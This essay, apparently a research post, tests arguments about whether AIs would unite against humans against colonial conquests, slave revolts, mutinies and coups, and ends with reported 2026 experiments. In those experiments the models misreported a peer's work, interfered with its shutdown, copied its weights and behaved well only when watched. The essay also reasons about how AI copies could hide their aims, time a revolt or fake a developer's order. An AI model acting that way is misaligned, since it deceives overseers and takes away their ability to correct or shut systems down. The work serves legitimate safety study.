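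Humans did not need to unite against horses to dominate them. At Schöningen in Germany, archaeologists found wooden spears at least 200,000 years old among the bones of butchered horses. A small band of hunters could have killed these animals. Later, a single family could own a horse, and rival armies rode horses into battle against each other for thousands of years. If AIs came to dominate people in the same way, they could fight each other throughout, with people serving on every side.

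## Conquest and colonial rivalry as precedents

European colonialism is Kokotajlo's main example of conquerors who fought each other and still won. In a 2019 comment that he later quoted to Hanson, he wrote that the European powers were constantly at war with each other, yet divided up Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American who reasoned like Hanson and told his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. The man believed that the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would protect his tribe too. Kokotajlo wrote that he would have been "disastrously wrong". He expected competing AIs to find a way to exclude humans from their final deal, as European powers had often done to their native allies.

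Europeans often settled their rivalries in ways that harmed other peoples. But native allies kept far more in some places than in others, and these differences matter for the comparison with AI.

### Tlaxcala and the Spaniards

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, the most powerful people there were the Mexica, who led the alliance of three cities now known as the Aztec empire. Nearby Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four small states, had fought them for generations and recently suffered under a Mexica blockade. Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* describes how Tlaxcala's council split over the Spaniards' offer of an alliance. The council decided to accept in public, attack anyway, and blame other peoples if the attack failed. When the Spaniards held out, the Tlaxcalans made peace and joined them.

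The alliance almost ended the next summer, after the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. Mexica envoys offered Tlaxcala a quarter of Mexica territory if it destroyed the survivors. Xicotencatl the younger, who had wanted to fight the Spaniards from the start, was eager to accept, but the council refused. According to the historian Federico Navarrete's *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021), the Tlaxcalans then made Cortés agree to better terms for them before they renewed the alliance. The Spaniards were now the weaker side, and Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed them by changing sides.

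Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies by the final assault in May 1521, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Navarrete doubts that Cortés really commanded these armies, since he needed their food and barely understood their politics. Each ally had its own aim. Chalco wanted to undo a conquest from fifty years earlier, and Texcoco wanted power at the expense of its old partners. Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but his allies insisted on first taking the Mexica's tributaries from them, which let the allies install friendly rulers along the way. They probably expected the war to end as earlier ones had, with the Mexica surrendering, changing their rulers and keeping their city.

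Few people in Mexico could have seen the Spanish conquest as a war between Europeans and Indians. "Indian" was the Spaniards' word, and the Tlaxcalans shared a language and much of their culture with the Mexica but hated them. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), rejects the myth that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people. The case of AIs and humans would be different, because people already speak of them as two sides.

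The Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them several towns and freedom from tribute. Nobody had written the promises down, and Spanish officials largely ignored them (Smith 2019, *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala*). The Tlaxcalan council petitioned the Crown for decades. One petition, a large painted cloth, showed Tlaxcalans fighting alongside the Spaniards, feeding them and housing them. The king pledged autonomy in 1535, and the Crown exempted the Tlaxcalans from tribute in 1585.

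These concessions brought the Tlaxcalans some benefit. The historian Andrea Martínez Baracs writes in Letras Libres (2024) that they still paid heavy taxes under other names, but that their council ran the province until Mexico became independent in 1821. Franciscan friars helped them defend it against Spanish landowners and the viceroy's plans. When the viceroy wanted Jesuits to serve the new Tlaxcalan settlements in the north, the settlers produced a royal order in favour of the Franciscans, and he gave way. Tlaxcala thus found allies among the Spanish long after the war that had made it valuable to them.

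The Purépecha, who were also allies of Spain and old enemies of the Mexica, fared worse. They surrendered without a fight and received similar autonomy, but in 1530 the conquistador Nuño de Guzmán conquered them anyway, on the grounds that they weren't handing over enough gold. Ocon notes that Tlaxcalan soldiers took part. The Tlaxcalans later boasted of helping to subdue more than 50 peoples, according to another essay by Federico Navarrete (Navarrete Linares 2021). Each victory removed a people that might have helped Tlaxcala resist Spain.

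Disease then shifted power much further. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, Garfias and Sellars studied how the Crown took control of Mexico from the Spanish colonists who at first governed it on the Crown's behalf. These colonists kept much of the revenue, but the Crown needed them in case of native revolts. Over the first century of Spanish rule, central Mexico lost up to 90% of its native population, mostly to disease. As revolt became less of a threat, the Crown replaced the colonists with its own officials, and did so sooner where the population fell faster. In Yucatán, where the population stayed relatively dense, the old system lasted well into the 18th century.

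To test whether epidemics drove the change, Garfias and Sellars used tree rings to find severe droughts followed by heavy rain, weather that tended to bring outbreaks of a disease probably carried by rodents. They found the same pattern when they used this weather to predict the fall in population. The colonists who lost power were Spaniards, so the study is only indirect evidence about native allies. But it suggests that the Crown shared power as long as it feared a revolt.

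### What the conquistadors' quarrels show

Kokotajlo's essay also covers Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI could take over only if it had overwhelming technology or more power than everyone else combined. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror offers people someone to rally around, beats one rival at a time, and uses the allies gained from each victory in the next battle. In the comments, he said native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

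This is a good account of what happened in Mexico, but it describes a coalition of Spaniards and indigenous allies. By analogy, one AI with many human followers would defeat other humans, and Kokotajlo suggested imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. The essay is therefore better evidence that AIs could win than that they would side with each other.

Kokotajlo was astonished that the conquistadors succeeded while betraying one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru. Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler had exploited these divisions and prevailed. He thought superior cunning was part of the answer, but mostly that the conquistadors "presumably were united in the ways that mattered". This explanation comes close to assuming what the example is supposed to show.

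Some local rulers did try to exploit divisions among the Spanish. Spanish chroniclers report that Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, exchanged messages with the commander who had come to arrest Cortés. In Peru, the rebel ruler Manco Inca sheltered several Spaniards from the losing side of the civil war. They murdered him in the 1540s, apparently hoping that the winners would pardon them. Kokotajlo expects this kind of loyalty among AIs. The fugitives showed it because only the Spanish authorities could pardon them.

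*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* draws a different lesson. It argues that Cortés attacked early because he feared another European would get there first. AI factions might likewise start a war before they were ready, and need human allies to win it. People might then defeat the first attempt, as the Mexica nearly defeated Cortés. The essay adds that Spain gave its allies substantial long-term benefits, and that AIs might keep promises to protect their reputations. Tlaxcala's history partly supports this, but the Tlaxcalans had to petition for more than sixty years to get their exemption from tribute.

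### Settlements among the powers in Africa and China

The Berlin Conference fits Kokotajlo's description better. From November 1884 to February 1885, thirteen European governments, counting the Ottoman Empire, and the United States discussed trade and territorial claims in Africa. No African government took part. The delegates agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on rules for notifying one another of new claims on the coast. Pairs of powers settled most of Africa's borders later. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested requiring the free consent of the people whose land the powers claimed, but the conference did not adopt the idea.

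African rulers had signed many of the treaties behind these claims. Some wanted trade or weapons, others wanted protection from a neighbour or another European power, and many had little idea what they were signing. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium collected hundreds of treaties along the Congo. A European government could show a treaty to other European governments as proof of its claim, but an African ruler had no court to turn to if the Europeans broke it. Jaja, a merchant king in the Niger Delta, accepted British protection in 1884 only after the British consul struck out a clause on free trade. Three years later another British official accused him of obstructing trade, promised him safe passage to a meeting and then deported him.

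Other allies received a share of the gains. In the 1890s the kingdom of Buganda, in what is now Uganda, fought beside the British against its old rival Bunyoro. The British gave Buganda some of Bunyoro's land, and an agreement in 1900 let its king keep his throne and gave its leading chiefs private estates. The Ganda still became subjects of the British Empire, but they gained more from the alliance than most of their neighbours did.

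The European powers divided Africa without a major war partly because none of them thought African land was worth one. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and the French government eventually withdrew its men. This restraint ended in 1914, when a war that began in Europe spread to Africa, where African soldiers fought on both sides. AIs might be less restrained if they were dividing the resources they most depended on.

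China in 1900 comes closest to a case of all the outsiders acting together. The Boxers, a movement in northern China, were killing missionaries and Chinese Christians. In June the imperial court backed them, and its troops joined them in besieging the foreign diplomats in Beijing. Eight powers sent troops: Japan, Russia, Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Austria-Hungary. A force of about 20,000 took the city in August, with Japan supplying the largest contingent.

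The siege gave rival governments a common cause because it endangered all their diplomats at once. An attempt to shut down every AI, loyal or not, might also give AIs a common cause. People worried about a coalition would do better to make clear that AIs that behave well have nothing to fear.

Even then, not all Chinese officials sided against the foreign powers. Governors in the south and centre ignored the court's declaration of war and agreed with foreign consuls to protect foreigners and their property if foreign troops stayed out. This spared their provinces an invasion, but the provinces still had to help pay the indemnity that the powers imposed in 1901, which was 450 million taels of silver plus interest over 39 years.

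The powers made China pay an indemnity but left the dynasty in place, partly because none trusted the others with a share of China. Their unity did not last long. Russia had occupied Manchuria during the crisis and was slow to leave. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, and two years later Japan went to war with Russia, mostly on Chinese soil.

### North America after the French defeat

Native nations in eastern North America played Britain and France off against each other for more than half a century. The Iroquois, a confederacy in what is now New York State, made peace with France in 1701 and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. That summer, they also placed a vast hunting ground further west, much of which they didn't control, under the English king's protection. Both empires then had a reason to keep the Iroquois friendly.

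France was a more generous ally than Britain because it was weaker in North America. In about 1750 it had fewer than 100,000 colonists in Canada and the surrounding region, while Britain's mainland colonies had over a million. French officials gave the nations around the Great Lakes regular presents and helped settle their disputes, and in return those nations did much of the fighting. They made up most of the force that destroyed General Braddock's British army in 1755. The theory of three-party alliances predicts this, since the side with fewer soldiers of its own had to offer more for help.

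This leverage largely disappeared when Canada surrendered in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans, in a treaty its native allies had no part in negotiating. Many of these allies went to war with Britain that year and took eight forts. Britain soon became more generous again and banned settlers from crossing the Appalachian Mountains, though many crossed anyway. The nations could still win concessions by fighting, but no longer by threatening to join the French.

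The American Revolution created a new rivalry that ended in a similar way. Many native nations fought for Britain, but in the 1783 peace treaty Britain gave the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States without mentioning them. In 1794, when American troops defeated a native confederacy near a British fort in Ohio, the British shut the fort's gates against the retreating warriors. During the War of 1812, many of these nations again fought beside the British. Britain began the peace talks by demanding a separate territory for them, but dropped the demand. The Oneida, who had sided with the Americans in the Revolution, also lost nearly all their land, mostly to New York State.

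The law did not protect the Cherokee from removal. They adopted a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 American soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move west. Kokotajlo's imaginary Hansonian would have been badly wrong about the Cherokee but partly right about Tlaxcala, whose people used Spanish law to govern themselves for three centuries.

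This difference arose partly because the newcomers wanted different things. The Spanish empire depended largely on native labour and taxes, so it had a reason to keep native communities going. American settlers mostly wanted the land without the people on it. AIs that needed human work would resemble the Spanish empire in this respect, while AIs that wanted only the energy and space people use would resemble the settlers.

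The settler population of North America was also growing, which makes it hard to say how much the end of the rivalry mattered. The population of the United States grew from about 4 million in 1790 to almost 13 million in 1830. With so many settlers, native nations would probably have lost much of their land even if France had kept Canada. But Amherst changed his policy within about a year of the French surrender, too soon for population growth to explain the change.

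### States that stayed independent

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. Its kings hired foreign advisers from several countries, reformed the government and gave up territory when they had to. In 1893 France sent gunboats to Bangkok and took most of what is now Laos. By 1909 Siam had also handed land in Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. But in 1896 Britain and France had agreed to keep their troops out of the central river basin, the heart of the kingdom, because each would rather leave it to the Siamese than see the other take it.

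That agreement is an awkward example for both sides of the AI debate. The two powers made it without Siam, which is the kind of deal Kokotajlo describes, but it helped Siam survive. People might likewise keep control of something valuable, such as a group of power stations, if rival AIs each feared that the other would seize it. This would be safe only while the rivals were roughly equal in power and neither could take the power stations before the other reacted.

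Ethiopia relied more on its own army. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy in two languages. The Amharic version allowed him to use Italy's diplomats to deal with other powers, but the Italian version required him to. Italy claimed on that basis that Ethiopia was its protectorate, and Menelik rejected the claim. He had been buying rifles from Italy and its rivals, and in 1896 his army of perhaps 100,000 crushed a much smaller Italian force at Adwa. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence.

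Ethiopia later suffered from rivalry among the powers. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Britain and France wanted Italian help against Nazi Germany and imposed only weak sanctions. They might have acted very differently if they had not feared Germany. Italy occupied the country until 1941. By then Britain was at war with Italy, and British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

### The problem with choosing cases

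Kokotajlo warns at the start of his essay that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI, but he denies cherry-picking them. He argues that three spectacular conquests by people from one corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He had also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching.

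Making a prediction first was a reasonable precaution, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out the ones who failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In a larger failure, Hernando de Soto took about 600 men into what is now the southern United States in 1539, and about half survived to leave four years later, having conquered nothing. Even Albuquerque, whose plan Kokotajlo describes as complete by 1513, failed that year to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

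A list drawn only from peoples who lost their land will make European unity look more common than it was. A fair test of the coalition claim would include every case in which rival outsiders dealt with the same weaker people, whatever happened afterwards, and also cases in which the outsiders never combined. For example, France allied with the Ottoman Empire against the Habsburgs, who were fellow Christians, and in 1543 let the Ottoman fleet winter at Toulon. The Ottomans were too strong for France to treat as a target for conquest.

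Readers told Kokotajlo that epidemics explained the conquests better than technology or cunning. He at first added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. In his replies to readers of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, he pointed out that smallpox arrived when Cortés was already well into his conquest, struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and played no part in Albuquerque's success. But he also suggested that disease might have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies afterwards, which fits what Garfias and Sellars found. Epidemics may therefore matter more to his argument about what happens to a small force's allies than to his argument about how such a force can win.

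An AI takeover might have no equivalent of smallpox, but AIs could get a similar advantage by multiplying. A tenfold increase in the number of AIs would reduce humans' relative strength as much as the loss of nine-tenths of the human population. Software could also multiply much faster than a human population can.

Europeans also had ways to make agreements with each other before they arrived. In 1493 the Pope, whose authority Spain and Portugal both recognised, issued decrees on who could claim newly found lands. The next year the two kingdoms agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide them, 25 years before Cortés reached Mexico. The governments represented in Berlin had ambassadors, a common diplomatic language and long experience of treaties. These made it easier to end European wars and share out the gains, though they did not prevent the wars.

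AIs may have something similar, since they learn from much the same writing and can use the same technical standards, but people can use most of these too. When Cortés's first letter reached the Tlaxcalan council, nobody there could read it, and the messengers had to recite it from memory. People would be in the council's position only if AIs came to communicate in ways people could not follow.

Outsiders could sometimes join the group that made the rules. Western powers forced unequal treaties on Japan in the 1850s, and their citizens were exempt from Japanese courts until 1899. In 1900, Japan was one of the eight powers that sent troops to Beijing. It had rebuilt its army, industry and laws partly on Western models. This was possible because Japanese students could learn whatever Europeans knew. Kokotajlo doubts that people could catch up with AIs in the same way.

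## Slaves, soldiers and workers who rose against those they served, or did not

The conquerors of Mexico and Africa came from abroad and served their own governments. Hanson objected to Kokotajlo that AIs will differ from them because each will start out serving particular people. Slaves, soldiers and hired workers also served particular people. Many outnumbered their masters or held most of the weapons, and slaves had as strong a grievance as anyone. Even so, large revolts were rare, and when one came, some of the group usually fought against the rebels.

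### Why a shared grievance is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on a common interest unless they are forced or individually rewarded to take part. Suppose 100 captives each value freedom at 1,000, and a rebel loses 50 on average through injuries and punishment. If each rebel adds one percentage point to the chance of success, joining is worth only 10 to that rebel. Each captive does better to leave the fighting to others, so nobody fights, although all 100 together could have won their freedom at a loss of 50 each. In a group of ten, where each rebel adds ten points, joining is worth 100, which is more than the expected loss. Olson cited the historian Crane Brinton's finding that strikingly small numbers of people carried out the major revolutions.

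This is a problem for Kokotajlo's view that conspirators a little smarter and more rational than humans would probably manage a coup, since Olson's captives fail because they are rational. Some critics of Marx thought that workers had not united as he predicted because they didn't calculate their economic interests. Olson replied that workers who calculated very carefully might not unite either. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom discussed Olson's claim as the "zero contribution thesis", but people are less selfish than it implies. In experiments, they typically give about half their money to a common fund at first, even when keeping it all would pay better.

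*Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) applies Olson's argument to the ships that carried slaves across the Atlantic. Crews tortured and killed conspirators, and captives died in nearly every revolt, but all the captives would have shared the benefits of winning, whether or not they had fought. Marcum and Skarbek argue that captives could overcome this problem more easily when there were fewer of them and they were more alike. Traders responded to revolts, even failed ones, by hiring larger crews, which made the trade more expensive. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports the historian David Richardson's estimate that the added expense kept about a million other Africans from being shipped to America.

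People also differ in how much risk they will take. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described each person by a threshold, meaning the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose ten workers are considering a walkout:

| Workers' thresholds | Number who walk out |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

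In the top row, one worker leaves, but nobody is willing to be second. If a worker with a threshold of 2 quarrels with the foreman and becomes willing to follow just one other person, two workers are then outside. That is enough for the next worker to join them, and so on until all ten have left. Granovetter's example had 100 people in a square. He warned against judging what a crowd wants from what it does, since two almost identical crowds can behave so differently.

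Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve. If 100 people have an average threshold of 25, the riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) is 12, but everyone joins when it is 13. Variety can make revolt easier because some people will go first and others will go second. Goldstein's proposal to build AIs that think very differently from one another could therefore backfire, although it would make a plot harder to agree on. Copies of one model in identical situations would all have the same threshold, so none would start if it were 1 or more, and all would start at once if it were 0, with no small protest beforehand to warn overseers.

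Thresholds are hard to observe. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. They weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of pretending. A minor event may lead a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to do the same. A CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) gave a similar explanation of the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. By hiding how much they despised their governments, people misled each other about whether an uprising could succeed.

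If AIs hid their aims for fear of retraining, their obedience would reveal little to overseers or to other AIs. Unlike the Shah, overseers could question copies separately and as often as they liked, but this would work only if some copies did not realise that an overseer was questioning them.

### What soldiers expect other soldiers to do

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argued that officers in a coup mostly back the side they expect other officers to back, whatever their own politics, to avoid a civil war and being on the losing side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. For example, they may seize a radio station and announce that the whole army has joined them, which comes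 true if enough officers believe it. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more influence over what other officers believe.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's argument but thinks it underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies were from Ghana. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told other officers that the whole army was with them. Support collapsed after the radio reported that he was alive, because both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would not act against him. In Japan in 1936, the emperor's order to put down a rebellion ended any chance that undecided generals would join it. Turkish rebels seized a television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public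 through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

These cases suggest that loyalty can affect a coup even among people who mainly want to be on the winning side. If AIs expected most other AIs to obey a genuine order from their developer, few would believe a plotter's claim to have already won. An AI that passed messages between other agents would be more dangerous than most, because it could fake both the developer's order and the replies to it.

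### Four revolts

In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built a regiment of 800 to 1,000 young Turkic slaves, most of them from the steppes north of the Black Sea. Such slave soldiers, or mamluks, usually gained their freedom after training but remained attached to the man who had bought them. They lived together on an island in the Nile and spoke a language foreign to most Egyptians, so they could plot without special arrangements. Al-Salih died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, but his son Turanshah favoured his own followers and reportedly threatened to get rid of his father's mamluks. They killed him on 2 May 1250, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

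Al-Salih's method had won him the mamluks' loyalty, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir. An AI company could have the same problem if it trained a model to be loyal to its current managers and was then sold. The mamluks did not stay loyal to each other for long, either. Aybak, a mamluk who became sultan, had the regiment's leader killed in 1254, and many of its members fled to Syria. The new rulers kept buying slaves rather than freeing them, because each sultan wanted soldiers of his own.

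Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, had about half a million slaves and about 30,000 white inhabitants in 1791. Slaves who worked as foremen or coachmen could meet people from other plantations, and about 200 of them gathered one Sunday in August to plan a revolt. A rumour spread that the king of France had given slaves three free days a week and that the planters were hiding this. Some rebels set fires several days too early, and prisoners revealed the plan, but the authorities did too little to stop the revolt. It began on 22 August, and within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of plantations. The planters had trusted these foremen with authority and freedom of movement, which helped them organise, and an AI that manages other AIs would have similar advantages.

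Some slaves hid their masters or fought for them. That winter the rebel leaders offered to send most of their followers back to work in exchange for freedom for at most a few hundred people, but the colonial assembly refused. Meanwhile, white colonists were fighting each other over the French Revolution, and free people of colour were fighting for political rights. In 1793 Spain and Britain went to war with France, and all three wanted black soldiers. French officials abolished slavery in the colony that year, largely to gain the rebels' support. Toussaint Louverture, a general and former slave, then left the Spanish side for the French. Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802, but disease killed most of it and the former slaves defeated the rest. Haiti became independent in 1804.

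Competition among the powers in Saint-Domingue helped the slaves win, because each side armed them, fearing them less than it feared its rivals. Hanson expects competition among the owners of AIs to limit the harm AIs do, but companies or governments in a close race might similarly give AIs powers that they would not grant otherwise.

The Indian rebellion of 1857 divided the servants more deeply. The East India Company, a British firm that governed much of India, kept three separate armies, with over five Indian soldiers for every European one. In one of these, the Bengal Army, many soldiers came from the same northern districts and wrote to relatives and friends in other regiments. They resented the loss of allowances and the Company's annexation of Oudh, where many of them had families. Rumours that new cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat offended both Hindus and Muslims. On 10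 May, soldiers at Meerut freed comrades jailed for refusing cartridges, killed many Europeans and set off for Delhi. There they declared the Mughal emperor their leader, which gave scattered regiments a place to go and a cause to join.

Most of the Bengal Army's infantry regiments mutinied, or their commanders disarmed them before they could. The Madras Army, which recruited in the south, stayed loyal, as did most of the Bombay Army. Many Sikhs and other Punjabis fought for the British, as did Gurkhas from Nepal. The East India Company had conquered the Sikh kingdom less than ten years earlier, but it had done so with the help of Bengal soldiers, and many Sikhs did not want to restore a Mughal emperor. Well over half of the soldiers who recaptured Delhi for the British in September 1857 were Indian.

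The British sailors who mutinied at Spithead, an anchorage near Portsmouth, wanted better terms of service rather than power. In April 1797, during a war with France, the crews of 16 large warships refused to put to sea. Their basic pay had not risen since the 1650s. Each ship chose two delegates, who met regularly and kept order. The sailors promised to fight if the French fleet came out, which made it hard to call them traitors. They did not trust the navy's promises, so they insisted on a royal pardon and an act of Parliament to raise their pay. By mid-May they had both, and the navy had removed dozens of unpopular officers.

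Merchant ship crews planning a mutiny often signed a round robin, a statement with the signatures arranged in a circle so that the captain could not tell who had signed first. Leeson argues in *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* that sailors used it to overcome both the temptation to leave a mutiny to others and the reluctance to lead one. Signing also made it harder to back out, since the paper was evidence against everyone who signed.

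### Coups that owners already live with

Hanson thought that the usual defences against coups were mostly good enough for both armies and firms. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he added that one owner's loss of control did little harm to others, so he saw little reason to prepare for AI coups long in advance. He argued that people would understand the problem better once they saw how AIs did particular jobs, and that money invested until then would pay for more research.

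Companies use outside auditors and require two people to approve large payments. Governments move commanders between posts or keep rival forces that can check each other. After the 1857 rebellion in India, the British government took over the East India Company's army, raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery in British hands. It also recruited Indian soldiers from groups that it expected to balance each other. It then relied on this army outside India too. King's College London lists Abyssinia, Afghanistan, Burma and China among the places where Indian troops served between 1858 and 1914.

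Ordinary methods have a mixed record against coups. According to Lawfare, Singh found at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76% in North Africa and the Middle East, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia. He counted 471 attempts in total, more than nine a year. Long-established democracies had very few, and Singh's theory suggests this is partly because a general who expects every other officer to refuse to join will not try. Hanson's case is stronger for firms than for states, because company managers who ignore the owners also face courts and police.

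Hanson's claim that a coup mainly hurts its own victims is weaker. Sailors at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, mutinied before the Spithead dispute was settled, then made bolder demands and blocked trade with London. The government refused their main demands and cut off their supplies, and the mutiny collapsed. The navy hanged nearly 30 men. The sailors at the Nore had learned from Spithead that a mutiny could succeed, but not how far they could go. If copies of one model worked for many companies, a successful revolt at one company could likewise encourage copies at the others.

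### Atlantis and some real places

Kokotajlo answered Hanson's point about service with a story about Atlantis, whose people hire Europeans on their own terms but may not learn what the Europeans know. Mexico tried something similar in Texas. In the 1820s it gave land to American settlers who agreed to become Mexican citizens and Catholics. The settlers soon outnumbered the Mexican residents, and Mexico banned further immigration from the United States in 1830, but Americans kept coming. The settlers rebelled in 1835, and Texas declared independence the next year. Some Mexican Texans fought beside them, including Juan Seguín, who later became mayor of San Antonio. He fled to Mexico in 1842 after newcomers accused him of treason. Kokotajlo expects AIs to drop their human allies in much the same way.

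Qatar and the United Arab Emirates support Hanson's argument better. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in each and do most of the work, including much of the management, yet the ruling families remain firmly in charge. The workers come from many countries and usually plan to go home. Either government can expel people who cause trouble and hire replacements from elsewhere. The American settlers in Texas, by contrast, mostly came from one country, owned land and meant to stay.

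Hanson's taxi firm has similar protection if it can tell when its scheduling AI is causing trouble and can buy a replacement that isn't part of the same plot. The Atlanteans lack this protection because they may not understand European ideas well enough to spot trouble, and they can only replace Europeans with other Europeans.

Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a master who understands less than the servants, a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that choosing a more capable agent would leave the child worse off. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was governing for him, took the throne. But Henry VI, who became king as a baby in 1422, kept his throne while a council ruled for him until he was old enough. The nobles on the council watched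 each other, and all knew that Henry would one day be able to reward or punish them. The Atlanteans are like a child who never grows up, so the people who govern for them have less to fear.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho also compares AI with colonialism, which he considers the closest precedent for the cultural damage AI might do. But he proposes competition policy as a critical part of the solution, along with changes to political institutions. Competition policy would help people in Qatar's position more than it would help the Atlanteans, who could choose between European employers' agents but could not judge any of them.

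### Which obstacles would hold back AIs

Free riding might be a much smaller problem for AIs than for people. Olson's captives stay out of the revolt because each would personally bear the loss from joining. If every copy of a model cared only about the same outcome, a copy would count its own destruction as a loss only if it made that outcome less likely. In the example with 100 captives, the loss from joining would then fall from 50 to almost nothing, and a gain of 10 would be enough. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that if a few companies each ran one to three leading models in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds" making nearly all the decisions. If the copies of each model did act as one, ten plotting minds would be like the small groups that Olson thought could sometimes act.

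Fear of death would also matter less to such copies. A copy might end its own run to help the others, as some OpenAI agents did in 2026, whereas a rebel on a slave ship had only one life to lose. But a copy would still have reason to fear failure, because the developer could respond to a failed revolt by retraining all the other copies, which could defeat their shared aim. If a revolt had a 20% chance of success now and an expected 60% chance next year, a copy that cared about that aim would wait, while a desperate slave might not live another year. Copies with shared aims would therefore include fewer of the rash individuals who start human revolts too early, so people would get less warning from early revolts.

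AIs could also communicate far more easily than coachmen or sailors. Agents can exchange thousands of messages in the time it took to row between two ships at Spithead. But easy communication does not guarantee an uprising. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticised writers who moved too readily from simple threshold models to the idea that social media caused the Arab uprisings of 2011. Messages between agents usually pass through computers that a developer can monitor, while planters could not record what their coachmen said to each other. Detection would be a serious obstacle for AIs if developers read the messages and acted on them quickly, though the authorities in Saint-Domingue had several days' warning and still lost control.

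Divided loyalty kept more of the East India Company's soldiers from rebelling in 1857 than fear alone could have, and it may be the obstacle to AI systems uniting that developers can do most to strengthen. They could have models from different companies check each other's work and avoid giving any single model the power to shut systems down. But Abram Demski doubts the value of relying on more AI companies because they would all train their systems alike, and that concern applies here too. Most of the Bengal Army's dozens of infantry regiments similarly recruited in the same districts.

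## Experiments on whether language models side with each other

Having models from different companies check each other's work helps only if a model will report another's failures even when that could get the other shut down. In 2026, researchers tested whether models would do this, and the results give some direct evidence of how AI models treat one another.

### Protecting a peer from shutdown

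Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave AI models office tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done honestly. In some tasks, the model had to grade the work of this other model, its peer, and the work deserved a failing grade. In others, it had to manage files on a server that held the peer's weights. The model read company files or notes that described how well the two had worked together and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers never told the model to protect its peer, and they called it peer-preservation when it did.

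All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They were two Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), two Gemini 3 models from Google (Flash and Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Their misconduct included misreporting the peer's performance, interfering with its shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere, and complying only when people seemed to be watching. The Gemini models had the most extreme rates. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, but less often.

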